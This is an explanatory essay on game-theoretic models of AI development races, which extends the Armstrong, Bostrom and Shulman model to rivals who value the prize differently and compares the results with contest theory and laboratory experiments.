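# Do unequal beliefs about the prize make an AI race more or less safe?

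## How a race can push AI developers to cut corners on safety

In an AI race, companies or states each try to be the first to build a very powerful AI system. The winner may gain a dominant market position or an unmatched military advantage. But if the developers cannot control the system, it may cause a disaster that harms everyone. Safety work lowers that danger but takes time and computing power, so a developer that does less of it moves faster. In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies spoke in favour of slowing down. Each firm may still be reluctant to do so because it thinks a rival would press ahead, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

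Most models of such races assume that all the rivals value the prize equally. The prize is what a developer or state expects to gain from building the decisive system first and safely. But one rival may believe that the first advanced AI will settle the balance of power for good, while the other expects a useful product that competitors will soon copy. This difference could make the race safer than one between rivals who value the prize equally, because the doubting side competes less hard and the convinced side can slow down without losing. It could also make the race more dangerous, because the convinced side takes greater risks for a prize it thinks so large and is also more likely to build the AI that everyone has to live with.

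Both answers build on a mechanism that already operates when the rivals are equal.

### The basic model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave that mechanism a simple mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice*. They published it as a report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in 2013 and in a journal in 2016.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a number for how fast it could go if it took no precautions. Each team's c is drawn at random from between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect the risk, because their systems never run.

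A safe win is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival wins safely, the other teams each get 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e the enmity between the teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that at e = 0.4, a team regards another team's win as 40% as bad as a disaster. The prize gap is the difference in value, for one side, between winning safely and seeing the rival win safely, and e is that gap as a share of the difference in value between winning safely and disaster. Even a firm with no ill will towards anyone has a high e if it expects first place to be worth a fortune and second place almost nothing.

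To predict what the teams will choose, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. They begin with a case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew how much money and staff they had but not how hard the problem was or which route would solve it.

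Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. One team then considers lowering its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, because capabilities are spread over a range of width µ and a head start of ε changes the winner in about that share of cases.
- Winning is worth s to it, and letting a rival win is worth (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the extra chance of winning brings a gain of ε × es/µ.
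- Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail. That costs it ε/n.

At the equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so es/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en).

If µ is as large as en or larger, the formula would give 1 or more, and the teams simply choose full safety.

With two teams and µ = 0.6, if enmity (e) is 1, so that losing is as bad as disaster, then s = 0.6/2 = 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, then s = 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. Enmity would have to fall to 0.3 before both teams chose to be fully safe.

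Suppose that e = 1 and both teams start at full safety. Each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.50. If one team drops to a safety level of 0.9 while the other stays put, its chance of winning rises to about 65% and its expected payoff to about 0.59. The other team has the same incentive, so each keeps undercutting the other until both reach 0.3. At that level, cutting safety by another 0.1 would lower a team's payoff from 0.15 to about 0.13, and raising safety by 0.1 would lower it to about 0.14, so both stay. Each now expects 0.15 instead of the 0.50 it expected when both were at full safety. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet effect or race to the bottom, in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others until nobody gains from going further.

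Economists use "race to the bottom" in slightly different ways. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) use it to describe firms releasing AI too early because of the advantage of being first. They also find a case where firms release AI too late because they want rivals to do the risky experimenting for them.

### When the teams know who is ahead

Matters change if every team can see every other team's capability. The most capable team (the leader) then always wins, but the runner-up limits how safe it can afford to be. Let the leader's advantage in capability be Δ and its safety level s. To overtake, the second team must go just below s − Δ, and its AI would then be safe with a probability of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking does not pay as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, which is to say as long as s is no more than Δ/e. So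 the leader settles at

s = Δ/e,

capped at 1. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 when e = 1 and 0.4 when e = 0.5. Once its lead is as large as e, it can be completely safe and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve a third case, in which each team knows only its own capability. For two teams and µ = 0.6, their formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

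| What the teams know | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 70% | 40% |
| Only their own | 80% | 73% |
| Everybody's | 80% | 60% |

In both columns, the race is safest when teams have no information, a result the paper describes as surprising. With public information, the danger comes from close races. A leader with a rival just behind it must cut nearly all its safety precautions to stay ahead, and close races are common when µ is small.

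This result depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) call that a strong assumption and instead let a team's probability of winning rise with its advantage. They find that races are less risky when every team's capability is public than when each team knows only its own, except where a small advantage almost guarantees victory. Teams that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, which reduces risk by more than corner-cutting (giving up safety work to go faster) by teams that discover they are close increases it.

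### What each parameter does

The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. When µ is high, teams usually differ a lot in capability, and skimping on safety seldom changes who wins. When µ is near 0, the teams are nearly identical and can only get ahead by being less careful, so the equilibrium is no safety. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change µ much, since the technology largely determines it, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks does little to speed up development.

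Enmity determines how much a team gains by winning rather than losing, and they see more room to act here. Trust between the teams, shared discoveries or a joint project would all lower enmity (e). Bova and colleagues work out one such measure, an agreement that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. This shrinks the gap between first and second place, which is equivalent to lowering e in the formulas.

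More teams make the race more dangerous when nobody knows anyone's capability. With µ = 0.6 and e = 1, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 70% to 80%. With more teams, each one is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but the speed it gains by cutting corners is worth as much as before.

### Shared and private disasters

Every team gets a payoff of 0 in a disaster, whoever caused it. Bova and colleagues point out that this assumes the disaster hits all teams equally. If a failed AI harmed only the team that built it, a careful team could let a reckless rival ruin itself.

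Armstrong and colleagues do not solve that variant, but their steps still apply once the loser's payoff is changed to 1 − e whether or not the winner's AI fails. Winning is then worth s − (1 − e) more than losing, and the equilibrium becomes s = µ/n + 1 − e, again capped at 1. With two teams, µ = 0.6 and e = 0.5, the winner's AI fails 20% of the time, compared with 40% when the disaster is shared. At e = 1, it fails 70% of the time in both variants, because a loser gets nothing either way.

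Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the contrast further in a model of when to deploy. A shared catastrophe in this model harms both players equally whoever deploys, so making it worse doesn't deter them from deploying, whereas a penalty that falls only on the deployer does. But the result for shared catastrophes depends on how the rival responds to a pause. Fudenberg and Koh also study a fully shared disaster, and in their model a high enough risk rules out the equilibrium in which both firms always race. Their model lets each firm see the other pause and pause in return. Tan treats the rival's rush as given, so waiting doesn't prevent the catastrophe.

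The pressure to cut corners remains even when careless developers alone bear the risk. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which careless developers move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, but only they risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When the final prize is large and close, the racers as a group do better by being safe if the probability of a setback is above about 33%. Yet careless development still spreads among them unless that probability is above about 78%. The paper reports the same pattern when the other racers share the harm.

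There is also a little evidence from people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, with a private risk that could build up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The planned comparison, between 60% and 90%, showed no significant difference in unsafe choices. In unplanned analyses, the most robust predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. That fits the ratchet, but a game between individuals is weak evidence about companies or governments.

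### What a model of this kind can show

Han and colleagues give the usual reason for modeling the AI race, which is that data are scarce and a model at least makes clear which outcomes follow from which conditions. In the basic model, no team is malicious or mistaken about the danger, but each still cuts its safety after correctly weighing its own risk, and the race can end in a 70% chance of disaster.

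The model can't be used to estimate how likely a real disaster is, because nobody knows how to measure µ or e for an actual company. The 70% comes entirely from the values put in. More detailed models have the same problem. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates that three racing labs would go from AI that automates programming to AI that outdoes the best human experts in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research. Gan states that these figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed is an input taken from another group's worked example.

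At most, one can hope that the direction of an effect carries over to the real world, and even that can depend on a model's assumptions. For example, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, agree with Armstrong and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms raises the danger, but Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two competitors are the worst case. In the 2025 model, every developer ends up with a working product, and the least cautious of them sets the risk for all. With many rivals, a firm is less likely to change who wins by pushing harder, so it has less reason to do so. One therefore has to decide which model better describes the industry before trusting a result about the number of competitors.

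We can be more confident about the effect of enmity, e, when all teams have the same e, because lowering it never makes the race more dangerous in any of the three information cases. Armstrong and colleagues make this assumption. In a footnote, they list different levels of enmity between different teams as a possible refinement, but they don't include it in their model. We therefore can't tell from s = µ/(en) or s = Δ/e which value of e to use when one side's enmity is 0.9 and the other's is 0.2.

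## What a stronger belief in the prize changes in the basic model

To put two rivals with different beliefs into the basic model, one first has to turn each belief into a value of e. Suppose one side thinks that a safe win is worth W to it, that a rival's safe win is worth L, and that a disaster would cost it D, all compared with the world as it is today. In the basic model, a disaster is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1. Adding D to every payoff moves disaster to 0, and dividing by W + D then moves a win to 1. A rival's win comes out at (L + D)/(W + D), which is 1 − e in the basic model, so

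e = (W − L)/(W + D).

The top of the fraction is the prize gap. The unit doesn't matter, because it cancels.

The number e is also the highest chance of disaster a side would accept to win rather than let its rival win safely. Letting the rival win safely is worth 1 − e, and winning with a 1 − s chance of disaster is worth s, so the side prefers to win as long as 1 − s is less than e. A developer with an e of 0.4, for example, would accept up to a 40% chance of disaster to come first.

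A developer that values a win at 10, a rival's win at 2 and a disaster at −10 has an e of 8/20, or 0.40. The table shows what happens as it comes to believe in larger stakes, one step at a time.

| What the developer believes | W | L | D | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Winning is worth ten times as much | 100 | 2 | 10 | 0.89 |
| A rival's win is also worth ten times as much | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.73 |
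| A disaster is also ten times as bad | 100 | 20 | 100 | 0.40 |

The developer behaves exactly the same in the last row as in the first, although it thinks AI matters ten times as much.

### The size of the prize and the prize gap

Someone who expects AI to transform the world will therefore not necessarily compete more recklessly than a sceptic. If new medicines and cheap energy will reach everyone no matter who builds the system, L rises along with W. If a more powerful system would also do more harm when it failed, D rises too. A side becomes more willing to cut corners on safety when it believes that the winner will keep most of the gains, or that the loser will be at the winner's mercy.

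The windfall agreement that Bova and colleagues study shows the two effects separately. Suppose firms promise to give away half the winner's profits, and each firm regards money going to good causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. A safe win is then worth 0.8 to the winner instead of 1. If e was 0.8 before the agreement, the value of a rival's safe win to the loser rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The lower value of winning doesn't affect safety by itself, because multiplying both the winner's and the loser's payoffs by the same factor doesn't change the firms' decisions. But the loser now gets half as much as the winner instead of a fifth, so the firms behave as if e were 0.5.

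Gan makes a similar separation in a model of competing labs. One lab wins a commercial prize, and every lab keeps a stake of its own if no disaster occurs. Only the prize's share of the total value affects how hard the labs race. Gan's scenario has three labs and a prize three times as large as each lab's stake, so the prize makes up half of the total value. If the labs came to believe that the prize and the stakes were all ten times larger, they would race just as hard as before. If they came to believe that only the prize was ten times larger, its share would rise to 0.91. By Gan's formula, the reduction in danger that a lab requires before it accepts a month's delay would then rise by nearly three quarters.

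Gan also considers a prize of the same size that goes to a lab at random, so that speed doesn't help to win it. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to 12%, compared with 6% when one rule sets the pace for every lab. The contest therefore seems to account for about 91% of the difference between racing and a common rule. The figure is only 39% if each lab first has to take full account of the danger that its own research adds, because doing so already removes part of the difference. Either way, the labs slow down even though their beliefs about the value of AI stay the same.

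Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a prize gap can be large for two different reasons. The rivals may be hostile, which lowers L, or the technology may bring much more power, which raises W and may also lower L. The researchers expect little corner-cutting among states developing the next fighter jet, even if the states are bitter enemies, because coming second does them little harm. So e can rise when rivals come to expect more power from the technology, even if their relations haven't changed.

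Believing that a disaster would be worse has the opposite effect. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) set the value of a safe win at 1 and allow the harm from an uncontrolled AI to be larger than that. On their scale, e is the winner's advantage divided by 1 plus the harm from a disaster. If the winner takes everything, e is 0.5 when a disaster is as bad as a win is good, and 0.1 when it is nine times as bad. They cite expert statements, polls and government actions since 2023 to argue that states see this harm as growing. That would lower e unless the same states are also becoming more convinced of the winner's advantage.

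There is no natural upper limit to e. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how officials in a future race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, which corresponds to an e of at least 0.10. If they thought a rival's victory worse than a disaster, e would be above 1. For example, e is 1.25 when W and D are 10 and L is −15. Armstrong and colleagues leave out such cases. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) also keep e below 1 in *Safety Not Guaranteed* and call this an important limit on their analysis. The calculations below use the same range.

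### Two teams that disagree

Most later models keep the two sides alike, as Armstrong and colleagues did. Tan leaves unequal losses from ruin to future research, and Roussel and colleagues do the same with unequal beliefs about how bad a disaster would be. The results below extend the basic model to two teams with different values of e. They are new calculations and don't come from a published paper.

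Each team knows how much the other wants to win, and they agree on how dangerous any given safety level is. They disagree only about what the outcomes are worth. The calculation doesn't depend on which team is right about the prize, because each team acts on its own belief.

Start with the case in which nobody knows anyone's capability. Team 1 has enmity e₁ and safety level s₁, and team 2 has e₂ and s₂. Let P be the chance that team 1 wins. Let f measure how often the race is close enough for a small change in safety to decide it, so that a team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by fε. (In technical terms, f is the density of the difference in capability at the point where the two teams tie.)

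The gain and the cost of such a cut balance as they do between equal teams, except that each team now has its own e and its own chance of winning. For team 1, the gain is fε[s₁ − (1 − e₁)s₂] and the cost is εP. Team 2 wins with probability 1 − P, so the two conditions for an equilibrium are:

P = f[s₁ − (1 − e₁)s₂]

1 − P = f[s₂ − (1 − e₂)s₁]

If e₁ and e₂ both equal e, then P is one half, f is 1/µ, and the conditions reduce to the earlier formula for two teams, s = µ/(2e).

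Now suppose team 1 is fully convinced (e₁ = 1) and team 2 is indifferent to who wins (e₂ = 0). Their safety levels differ by d, so s₂ = s₁ + d.

- Team 2 is the more careful one and wins only if its capability is higher by more than d. When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ, the chance of that is (µ − d)²/(2µ²), and f is (µ − d)/µ².
- Team 2's condition reduces to 1 − P = fd. Putting in the two expressions gives (µ − d)/2 = d, so d = µ/3. With µ = 0.6, that is 0.2.
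- It follows that P = 7/9 and f = 10/9. Team 1's condition is P = fs₁, so s₁ = 0.70 and s₂ = 0.90.
- Team 1 wins 7/9 of the time with a 30% chance of disaster, and team 2 wins 2/9 of the time with a 10% chance. The overall chance of disaster is 26%.

The other unequal pair in the table, with e₁ = 1 and e₂ = 0.5, leads to a quadratic equation, but the method is the same. All the figures are for µ = 0.6.

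| e₁ and e₂ | s₁ and s₂ | Chance that team 1 wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.60 and 0.60 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 and 1 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 and 0 | 0.70 and 0.90 | 78% | 26% |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.41 and 0.47 | 60% | 57% |

### More dangerous than what?

Whether unequal beliefs make this race safer depends on which equal race one compares it with.

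If both teams are indifferent and one becomes convinced, the chance of disaster rises from 0% to 26%. If both start with an e of 0.5 and one moves to 1, it rises from 40% to 57%. Two developers like the one in the earlier example, each with an e of 0.40, run a 25% chance of disaster. If one decides that winning is worth ten times as much, its e moves to 0.89 and the chance rises to 49%. If the other then does the same, the chance rises to 66%.

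Unequal beliefs make the race safer than it is when both teams are convinced. When both have an e of 1, the chance of disaster is 70%. It falls to 57% if one team's e drops to 0.5, and to 26% if that team stops caring who wins. The team that remains convinced also benefits, as its safety level rises from 0.30 to 0.70 and its expected payoff from 0.15 to 0.54.

Perhaps the fairest test of inequality itself is to compare equal and unequal beliefs with the same average. With an average belief of 0.5, the risk is 40% when both teams hold that belief and 26% when one team is at 1 and the other at 0. With an average of 0.75, the risk is 60% when beliefs are equal and 57% when they are 1 and 0.5. Inequality lowers the risk in both cases, though only slightly in the second.

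This last result fails when the average is low. Two teams at 0.3 are both fully safe. If one is at 0.6 and the other at 0, the indifferent team stays fully safe, but the team at 0.6 lowers its safety level to 0.89. That team wins two thirds of the time, so the chance of disaster is about 7%. When moderate teams are already fully safe, inequality can only add danger. For µ = 0.6, a pair with one indifferent team is safer than an equal pair with the same average only if that average is above about 0.33.

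### The likelier winner is the less safe one

In both unequal pairs in the table, the convinced team takes less care and wins more often. This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Suppose that team 1 has the higher e but is at least as safe as team 2. It would then win no more than half the time, so P would be no larger than 1 − P. Putting this into the two conditions and rearranging gives

(2 − e₂)s₁ ≤ (2 − e₁)s₂.

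Since e₁ is larger than e₂, the number multiplying s₁ is larger than the one multiplying s₂, so s₁ must be smaller than s₂, which contradicts the starting assumption. Unless both teams are fully safe, then, the convinced team must be less careful than the other. Because their capabilities come from the same range, it is also more likely to win.

The average safety level of the two teams is therefore a misleading measure of the danger. In the race between a convinced and an indifferent team, the average is 0.80, which would mean a 20% chance of disaster. The actual chance is 26%, because the less safe team builds the AI in 78% of cases.

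The less convinced team also lowers its safety when its rival is more convinced. A team with e = 0 is fully safe against an equally indifferent rival, but its safety drops to 0.90 against a convinced one, even though it gains nothing from winning in itself. The rival's AI would fail 30% of the time and its own only 10%, so it gives up a little safety to improve its chance of building the system itself. The safety of a team with e = 0.5 falls from 0.60 to 0.47 when its rival's e rises from 0.5 to 1. The team has less to lose from lowering its own safety because it now wins less often, and more to lose from a rival's victory because the rival has become more careless.

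Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same response when states differ in how much they mind a disaster. They suggest that democracies mind it more than autocracies do, because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. In the terms used here, a higher D means a lower e. A democracy in their model chooses a lower safety level against an autocracy than against another democracy, because the autocracy cuts corners. This response requires only a difference in payoffs, so it doesn't depend on how well regime type predicts a government's attitude to AI disasters. They also say a state might cut corners because it thinks its rival believes small advantages are decisive, even though the state doesn't believe this itself.

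A response of this kind can be all or nothing. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15% chance of disaster if it wins. They state their results as thresholds for the cost of a disaster, and one can rewrite these as thresholds for e. For two equally capable states, and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that they plot, the thresholds work out as follows:

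- A state with an e below about 0.10 pauses whatever its rival does.
- A state with an e above about 0.39 races whatever its rival does.
- A state in between pauses if its rival pauses and races if its rival races.

If two states both have e = 0.05, both pause and the risk of disaster is zero. If one of them moves to 0.9, it races alone, wins 82% of the time and raises the risk to 12%. If both are at 0.9, the risk is 15%. These results agree with those for teams that can choose any safety level. But two states at 0.3 can also keep up a joint pause, and if one of them moves to 0.9, both race and the risk rises from zero to 15%. Lowering one of two states from 0.9 to 0.3 leaves the risk at 15%, because a state at 0.3 still races against a rival that races. It drops out only if its e falls below 0.10.

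Here too, making beliefs unequal while keeping the same average can raise or lower the risk. Two states with beliefs of 0.45 both race, with a 15% risk, while a pair at 0.85 and 0.05 has a 12% risk. When the average is 0.3, two states with equal beliefs can both pause, but a pair at 0.55 and 0.05 again has a 12% risk. These figures depend on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues assume based on expert surveys, so the ranking of the results is more informative than their size.

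### When both sides can see who is ahead

If capabilities are public, a different question decides the outcome, namely which side is behind. The earlier formula s = Δ/e came from the second team's choice between overtaking and staying behind, so the e in it is the laggard's own. A leader that is ahead by Δ can therefore be as safe as

s = Δ/(the laggard's e),

up to a maximum of 1.

The leader's own e doesn't affect its choice of safety level. Whether the leader thinks second place is worthless or almost as good as winning, it does best by winning at the highest safety level that keeps the laggard from overtaking. With a lead of 0.2, that level is 0.25 if the laggard's e is 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 75%. If the laggard's e is 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

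This is the safest of several equilibria. In the others, the leader stays at a lower safety level because the laggard has set its own exactly Δ below the leader's and would win if the leader became any more careful. With a lead of 0.2 and a laggard whose e is 0.2, the leader's safety level can be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. In all but the safest equilibrium, the laggard chooses a level so low that it would regret winning, and it is willing to do so only because it is certain to lose.

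A small amount of luck removes that certainty. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, as upsets become ever rarer, rivals with the same e approach the safest equilibrium, where the leader's safety level is Δ/e and the laggard's is (1 − e) times that. When the two sides have different values of e, the equations also lead to the safest equilibrium, with the laggard's e in the formula. Stafford and colleagues also study the lowest-risk equilibrium when their model has more than one. They use it to describe the best case and warn that real rivals may fail to reach it.

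We can compare these races with those in the table by averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have, again with µ = 0.6. Each team leads half the time. If one team is convinced (e = 1) and the other is indifferent (e = 0), the race is perfectly safe when the convinced team leads, because nobody is trying to overtake it. When the indifferent team leads, it has a convinced rival behind it and the chance of disaster is 80%, so the average across all races is 40%. All the danger comes from races that the indifferent team wins, which is the reverse of what happens when capabilities are unknown.

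Even so, the answers to the three comparisons are much the same as before:

| Change in e₁ and e₂ | Capabilities unknown | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| One indifferent team becomes convinced (0 and 0 → 1 and 0) | 0% → 26% | 0% → 40% |
| One moderate team becomes convinced (0.5 and 0.5 → 1 and 0.5) | 40% → 57% | 60% → 70% |
| One convinced team becomes moderate (1 and 1 → 1 and 0.5) | 70% → 57% | 80% → 70% |
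| One convinced team becomes indifferent (1 and 1 → 1 and 0) | 70% → 26% | 80% → 40% |
| An average of 0.5 becomes uneven (0.5 and 0.5 → 1 and 0) | 40% → 26% | 60% → 40% |
| An average of 0.75 becomes uneven (0.75 and 0.75 → 1 and 0.5) | 60% → 57% | 73% → 70% |

When capabilities are public, an uneven split of enmity (e) is safer when average enmity is low, too. The average risk depends on the enmity of whichever team is behind, and each increase in that team's enmity adds less danger than the one before. Moving enmity from one team to the other therefore removes more risk than it adds, provided it widens the difference between them.

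The leader's own belief matters again once luck affects who wins. Suppose that a team whose score is higher by 0.1 wins 73% of the time, which Emery-Xu and colleagues treat as highly decisive, and that the leader is ahead in capability by 0.2. Solving their equations gives a 69% chance of disaster when e is 0.8 for both teams. If only the laggard's e drops to 0.2, the chance of disaster falls to 24%. If only the leader's e drops to 0.2, it falls to 64%. In that case the leader raises its safety level from 0.35 to 0.44, but it wins 56% of the time instead of 67%, and the laggard, which wins the other races, has a safety level of only 0.27.

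## Why a rival's weak interest lets the other side ease off

In the basic model, a convinced team takes more care against a doubting rival than against an equally convinced one. A similar pattern appears in contests, which are games where rivals can raise their chance of winning a prize by making more effort. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used a contest to explain why few groups lobby for a government favour and why they spend little relative to its value. The groups value the favour differently, and those that value it less tend to stay out. Economists call it a discouragement effect when a weaker or less interested rival makes less effort because it faces a stronger or keener one. The convinced side can then win with less effort.

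### When effort buys a share of the chances

In the simplest contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Side 1 values the prize at V₁ (its prize gap), and side 2 values it at V₂. If they make efforts x₁ and x₂, side 1 has a chance of x₁/(x₁ + x₂) of gaining V₁, and it uses up x₁ whether or not it wins.

- A little more effort raises side 1's chance of winning at the rate x₂/(x₁ + x₂)². Side 1 stops where the gain from this equals the cost, so V₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1.
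- In the same way, side 2 stops where V₂x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1.
- Together, these conditions give x₁/x₂ = V₁/V₂, so side 1 wins with probability V₁/(V₁ + V₂).
- Putting this back into the first condition gives x₁ = V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)², and the total effort is V₁V₂/(V₁ + V₂).

| V₁ and V₂ | x₁ and x₂ | Total effort | Chance that side 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 and 1 | 0.64 and 0.16 | 0.80 | 80% |
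| 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.625 and 0.625 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |

The three comparisons come out as they did in the basic model. If one of two doubting sides becomes convinced, total effort rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If one of two convinced sides starts to doubt, the total falls from 2 to 0.8, and the side still convinced cuts its effort from 1 to 0.64. Uneven valuations averaging 2.5 produce a total of 0.8, compared with 1.25 for even ones.

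Each side's effort equals its valuation multiplied by both sides' chances of winning. If the two sides value the prize at 4 and 1, the convinced side's effort is 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64. The product of the two chances is largest in an even race, where extra effort is most likely to change the result. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) derives an effort rule of the same form for two firms with unequal research costs.

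The convinced side's effort is also always less than V₂, the value the doubting side places on the prize, because the formula for x₁ can be rewritten as V₂ × [V₁/(V₁ + V₂)]². If the doubting side values the prize at 1, a rival that values it at 10 makes an effort of 0.83, and one that values it at 100 makes an effort of 0.98. As V₂ approaches zero, so does the convinced side's effort, although a developer with no active rival may have other reasons to hurry.

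*Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (Nti, 1999) studies versions of this contest that differ in how strongly winning depends on effort. Raising the less interested side's valuation makes both sides try harder, but raising the more interested side's valuation makes that side try harder and its rival ease off.

The convinced side eases off slowly at first. If it values the prize at 4 and its rival's valuation falls from 4 to 2, its effort drops only from 1 to 0.89. Its effort drops to 0.64 when the rival's valuation reaches 1, and to 0.40 when the valuation reaches 0.5.

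The drop in total effort also overstates the benefit of unequal valuations if, as in the basic model, only the winner's conduct matters. Suppose the two valuations are m(1 + d) and m(1 − d), where m is their average and d measures the gap between them. Total effort is then (m/2)(1 − d²), and the winner's average effort is (m/4)(1 − d⁴). Compared with equal valuations of 2.5, valuations of 4 and 1 (d = 0.6) lower total effort by 36% but the winner's effort by only 13%. If one side values the prize twice as much as the other, the reductions are 11% and about 1%.

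### More than two rivals, and rivals that move first

A side that doubts the prize's value slows the race only if no other rival values it highly. Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, solve the Tullock contest for any number of players. Their solution implies that a third side stays out if it values the prize at no more than the total effort of the other two. If two developers each value the prize at 4, their total effort is 2, so a sceptical third that values it at 1 would stay out and would not slow them down.

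The order of moves also matters. In *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista analyze a contest in which one side commits its effort first and the other sees it before responding. If both sides value the prize at 4, the first side makes an effort of 1. If the rival values it at only 2, the first side makes an effort of 2 and the rival gives up. The rival's lower valuation doubles the first side's effort because driving the rival out is now worth the extra effort. The first side makes less effort than it would against an equal only when the rival's valuation falls below 1.

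### When the highest effort always wins

In an all-pay auction, the side that puts in more effort wins outright, and neither side gets its effort back. No fixed pair of efforts can be an equilibrium, because a side could beat any predictable effort by going slightly higher. Both sides therefore choose their effort levels at random.

The doubting side never puts in more effort than V₂, the value it places on winning. The convinced side, which values winning at V₁, can guarantee a win by going just above V₂, so its expected gain is V₁ − V₂ and the doubting side's is zero. Each side must also randomise its effort so that its rival does equally well with any effort the rival might choose. The probabilities the convinced side gives to different efforts therefore depend on its rival's valuation, not on its own.

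The more confident side values the prize at V₁, and the doubting side values it at V₂, which is lower. The confident side is equally likely to pick any effort between 0 and V₂, so its average effort is V₂/2. The doubting side makes no effort with probability 1 − V₂/V₁ and otherwise picks from the same range in the same way, so its average effort is V₂²/(2V₁). With valuations of 4 and 1, the doubting side makes no effort three quarters of the time, and average effort is 0.5 for the confident side and 0.125 for the doubting side.

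Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, credit this equilibrium to Hillman and Riley and extend the analysis to cases in which several players have the same valuation. They find that adding more rivals who value the prize as little as the first never raises the expected total effort. They also point out that high valuation and high ability are interchangeable in this model. A side that needs half the resources for the same effort behaves like one that values the prize twice as much. A capable developer with a moderate interest in winning may therefore discourage its rivals as much as a less capable one with a very strong interest.

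The all-pay auction differs from the Tullock contest in one of the three comparisons. If both sides value the prize at 1 and one then raises its value to 4, total effort rises in the Tullock contest but falls from 1 to 0.625 in the all-pay auction. The newly convinced side makes the same average effort as before, and its rival makes less. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, conclude that the usual claim that differences between contestants reduce effort has no robust theoretical foundation in single-round contests. In one class of common models, differences can either lower or raise total effort. The claim that a convinced side eases off when its rival starts to doubt is narrower, and it holds in both contests above when the two sides choose their effort at the same time.

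### What people do in laboratory contests

Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022), in *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, ran all-pay auctions with 240 participants in Bonn. The prize was worth 180 tokens to one member of each pair and 60 to the other. Under ordinary rules, which applied to 48 of the participants, theory predicts average bids of 30 and 10. Once participants had some practice, the averages were 33.3 and 12.4. The more interested participants therefore bid far less than the 90 that theory predicts, on average, when both people value the prize at 180. But the experiment had no version with equal valuations, so it doesn't show how much they would have bid against a rival who valued the prize as much as they did.

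Economists usually regard discouragement as a problem because contest organisers want effort. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues tested a remedy in which bids had an upper limit and the less interested participant won most ties. That participant's average bid rose to 26.1, from 17.5 under the same limit with ties split evenly. The other participant's bid fell from 35.2 to 25.7, so the total hardly changed, although the theory predicted it would double.

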